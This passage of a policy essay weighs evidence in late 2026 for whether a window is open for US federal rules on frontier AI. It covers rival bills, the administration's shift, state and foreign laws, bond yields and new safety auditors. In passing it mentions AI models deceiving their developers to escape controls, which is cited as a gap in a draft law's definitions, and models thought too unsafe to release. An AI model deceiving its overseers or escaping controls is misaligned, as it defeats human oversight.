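Counting proposals exaggerates how much choice there is. Members of Congress introduce more than ten thousand bills in a typical two-year term, and only a few per cent become law. Whether a proposal's backers can enact it matters more. Trump can issue orders alone, while the sponsors of the three proposals need majorities in both houses and then his signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress and would have to be reintroduced.

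The sponsors' chances may be better in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that would handle such a law, set out six principles for one in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). A committee vote on one of the designs, or talks between its sponsors and the White House over wording, would be much better evidence that a window is open than a fourth bill.

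### Old constraints loosening

Bills to regulate AI usually fail because the parties disagree, the companies object, or the president opposes them. If these obstacles weaken together, choices that were unrealistic a year earlier become possible. But the obstacles also seemed to be weakening in American politics in 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that an independent body license advanced AI models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI was also openly calling for licences at the time. No licensing law followed, and the federal government later opposed states that tried to regulate AI.

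Sponsors from both parties and friendly words from a company are weak evidence that a window is open, and both are easy to find again in 2026. In July, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill from one Democrat and one Republican requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Celeste Maloy says the SAFE AI Act would leave room for her state, Utah, to set its own safeguards.

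But SAFE AI has only one Republican sponsor, and FRONTIER has lost ground. Obernolte helped write the July version but is not formally a sponsor of the revised one, although Trahan says they are still talking. If he left because the bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, the change that satisfied critics of the earlier draft also drove away the bill's Republican co-author. In that case, the old constraint has mostly changed form and loosened little.

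The Trump administration's change of position is better evidence than another speech by somebody who agreed all along. For months, according to Bullock, officials dismissed national security risks from AI and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Their statements changed sharply after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order in June asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

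In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. Congressman Whitesides says the signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request does not commit anyone to a limit.

Draft legislation is more revealing than a statement. In October *Politico* published a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it arguably made keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. On his account, Anthropic wanted to use the window, but for a smaller reform than its public warnings suggested.

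The sharpest disagreement may be inside the companies. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest unreleased models can be safely released. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

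Two dozen sources cannot show how common these doubts are, since worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a journalist. Stories of models too powerful to release can also make the companies that built them look good. Even so, staff who doubt their own employer's product are useful allies for a legislator, who otherwise depends on the company for information about the product. Resignations, or testimony to Congress under oath, would be stronger evidence because the employee sacrifices or risks more.

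One response to these doubts, which Mills reports is under debate, is to stop releasing the most advanced models publicly and use them only inside the company. This would make the proposed laws less effective, because requiring a licence for release does little about models kept for internal use. Of the three proposals, SAFE AI deals with this most directly, because it would also have the government test models before internal use.

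### Similar jurisdictions choosing differently

If one shock hits several similar places and they respond differently, the shock probably did not determine the response. Boas proposed such differences as an early test of a critical juncture. California and New York, for example, both have large technology industries. If they made opposite choices for reasons peculiar to their legislatures, that would suggest legislators had real room to choose. If every state passed the same law whoever was in power, that would be evidence against a window.

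In July 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, New York was considering a bill that would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, while California's bill focused on transparency and whistleblower protection. California's governor signed its bill that September. New York's governor signed hers only after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's. She signed it in December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws.

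Congress then started with a draft, dated June 2026, that was nearly the same as the two state laws. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from FPF, a group that studies privacy law, compares the draft with those laws and finds differences in the definitions. For example, the draft does not require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident, but it leaves out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. CSIS sees an emerging consensus that companies should write and publish safety frameworks.

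Such agreement may mean that little else could pass, in which case legislators had less choice than they seemed to. It may also mean that California made a choice and others copied it, as drivers on Arthur's island copied whichever side of the road more drivers were using. In that case, the window was open in Sacramento in 2025, and the later laws are early signs of path dependence. SAFE AI is a useful test because its government evaluators and limits on growth differ greatly from California's approach. If it passed, that would show that legislators could agree on something other than published frameworks.

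Larger jurisdictions have taken more varied routes. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, surveys the rules due at the start of the year. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, its first to mention AI explicitly, took effect on 1 January and emphasizes central state oversight. The European Union's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, were due in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, until December 2027 at the latest for many uses and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as machinery.

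The proposed delay shows that Europeans could still change part of a law they had passed in 2024. It is weaker evidence about the most advanced models, because the Commission did not propose to postpone the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Britain has moved more slowly. Its Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. Instead, it relied on its AI Security Institute, which tests models with the companies' cooperation.

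Unfortunately, these places are not very similar. China's government already controlled what companies could publish online, and the EU usually regulates products before Britain or the United States does. Somebody who knew nothing about AI could have predicted much of their AI rules from this. Nagar and Eaves predict this kind of divergence, which can happen with very little choice. I would therefore give more weight to New York's move towards California than to the gap between the EU and China.

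### Investors' beliefs

Bond prices might show what investors expect of AI, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this argument in 2023 about transformative AI, meaning AI that would either speed up economic growth enormously or kill everyone. People who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer a higher interest rate, so both hopes and fears should push up long-term real rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In simplified form:

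real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth

γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1 per cent, γ is 1 and the economy grows by 2 per cent a year. If nobody fears extinction, the rate is 3 per cent. If people come to expect growth of 10 per cent a year, it rises to 11 per cent. If they instead expect growth to stay at 2 per cent but see a 3 per cent risk of extinction each year, it rises to 6 per cent.

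Real rates were low when the three economists wrote, and they concluded that investors gave little weight to transformative AI arriving soon. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected American government bonds then rose from about 1.5 per cent at the start of 2023 to about 2.5 per cent at the end of 2025. A rise is consistent with investors giving more weight to transformative AI, but the yield is still far below 11 per cent, and heavy government borrowing could explain the increase just as well.

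To separate AI from other causes, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) studied how American bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. The movements were large, mostly in long-term bonds, but on average yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model of the economy, this would mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried (or less hopeful) about extreme outcomes. Investors may have expected more from the new models than they got. Prices respond only to surprises, as with Lincoln's re-election, so even an important release can push yields down.

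The releases they studied are now old, and there were so few that other news in the same weeks could have affected the results. Asking people what they expect is more direct. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, including Halperin (2026), collected forecasts of AI's effects on the American economy. This avoids having to infer beliefs about AI from a price that also reflects deficits and inflation risk.

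Even if real interest rates could be read perfectly, they would measure the size of the shock people expect from AI, not how open the choice of institutions is. Two countries might both expect 10 per cent growth from AI, but in one a long-established regulator will obviously supervise it, while in the other nobody knows whether the companies, the president or the legislature will be in charge. Savers in both expect to be equally rich, so by this argument the interest rate should be the same. If anything, doubt about who will govern could lower the rate in the second country, because worried people save more. A sharp rise in real rates would be a good reason to look more closely at the other signs, but it could not replace them.

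### Signs of closing

The last sign that the window is closing is that one arrangement, or the lack of any, has begun to gain defenders. Early evidence would include companies and officials whose income depends on a new rule, contracts that would be expensive to break, and legislators who stop proposing alternatives. If governments were still easily replacing their own rules every few months, the window would still be open.

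Some of this has begun. In September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Super Intelligence Force has since given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. By January there should be firms with contracts, staff and methods for auditing AI models.

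These auditors will be an interest group, though it is not obvious what they will want. They would gain from a law that made audits compulsory, so they may help turn a voluntary accord into a permanent one. FRONTIER and MONITOR would probably suit them because both rely on independent organizations. They would have good reason to oppose SAFE AI, which would have government evaluators do much of the same work. If they do oppose it, a deadline that the White House set for its own purposes could affect which of the three designs survives.

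The current arrangements are still legally easy to reverse. The next president can revoke Trump's orders as easily as Trump revoked Biden's, and a company can leave a voluntary accord. But the informal practice of companies and officials settling releases privately may be harder to abandon than it looks. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR's requirement of approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If companies and officials get used to that approach, Congress may write it into law or decide that it no longer needs to legislate.

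Inaction is the more familiar danger. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Letting technology companies regulate themselves doesn't require a vote, and *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress has already let them do so once, with social media.

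Delay can continue after a law passes. Under SAFE AI, the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the time horizon would double five more times at the pace METR currently estimates. Meanwhile, the companies would be making their own decisions about models the drafters had not seen.

Signs of closing can mislead too. Interests that form around a rule sometimes lose, as the supporters of Biden's order did. And a legislature that has passed nothing may be deadlocked, with the choice postponed but still available. The test is whether the same law would be harder to pass or carry out next year. If Congress could pass SAFE AI in 2028 as easily as in 2027, and the law would work as well, waiting does not close the window. But if by then the strongest models run only inside companies and do most of those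 companies' research, evaluators would be entering organizations that could hardly work without the models, and a limit on growth would be much harder to impose.

### The six signs in December 2026

The signs mostly suggest that a window is open for federal rules on the most advanced models. Several designs are before people who could plausibly enact one within two years, and the administration's position has changed a lot since December 2025. The lack of a survey of expectations is a serious gap, because we do not know whether the executives and officials who matter think the question is open, or think the bills are for show and expect the White House to keep settling releases with the companies.

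The rival designs and the loosening constraints should not count as two separate pieces of evidence, because both owe a great deal to the alarm over Mythos in April. Suppose each sign is three times likelier in a real juncture than in an ordinary year. Together they would raise a starting probability of 5 per cent to about 32 per cent if they were independent, but only to about 14 per cent if the second merely repeats the first. The right figure is probably somewhere between, though the administration's reversal would justify a ratio higher than three. On balance a window seems more likely than not, but that is a judgment and does not follow from the arithmetic alone.

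Two of the signs conflict, because sponsors' proposals are diverging while the laws states have passed are growing more alike. Sponsors may propose freely, then settle on published safety frameworks as a compromise when they need votes. If that happens again in 2027, Congress will have had a narrower choice than the three proposals suggest. The bond market does not help resolve this, because its latest clear reading is from 2024, points in the opposite direction and concerns growth.

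The signs differ for other institutions. US states' authority over AI looks safer than it did when Trump signed his order, but a single national law could still end much of it. A binding treaty looks mostly out of reach, since CFR's experts expect little coherence even by 2035 and none of the American proposals would create an international body.

The earliest useful evidence will come in January, when the auditors should be in place and the bills will have lapsed. If Republicans beyond Maloy sign on when the sponsors reintroduce the bills, or if the White House starts negotiating their wording, the case that a window is open will be much stronger. If the bills return with the same few supporters while the companies and the Super Intelligence Force extend their private arrangements, the choice may already be passing to the people who made those arrangements.
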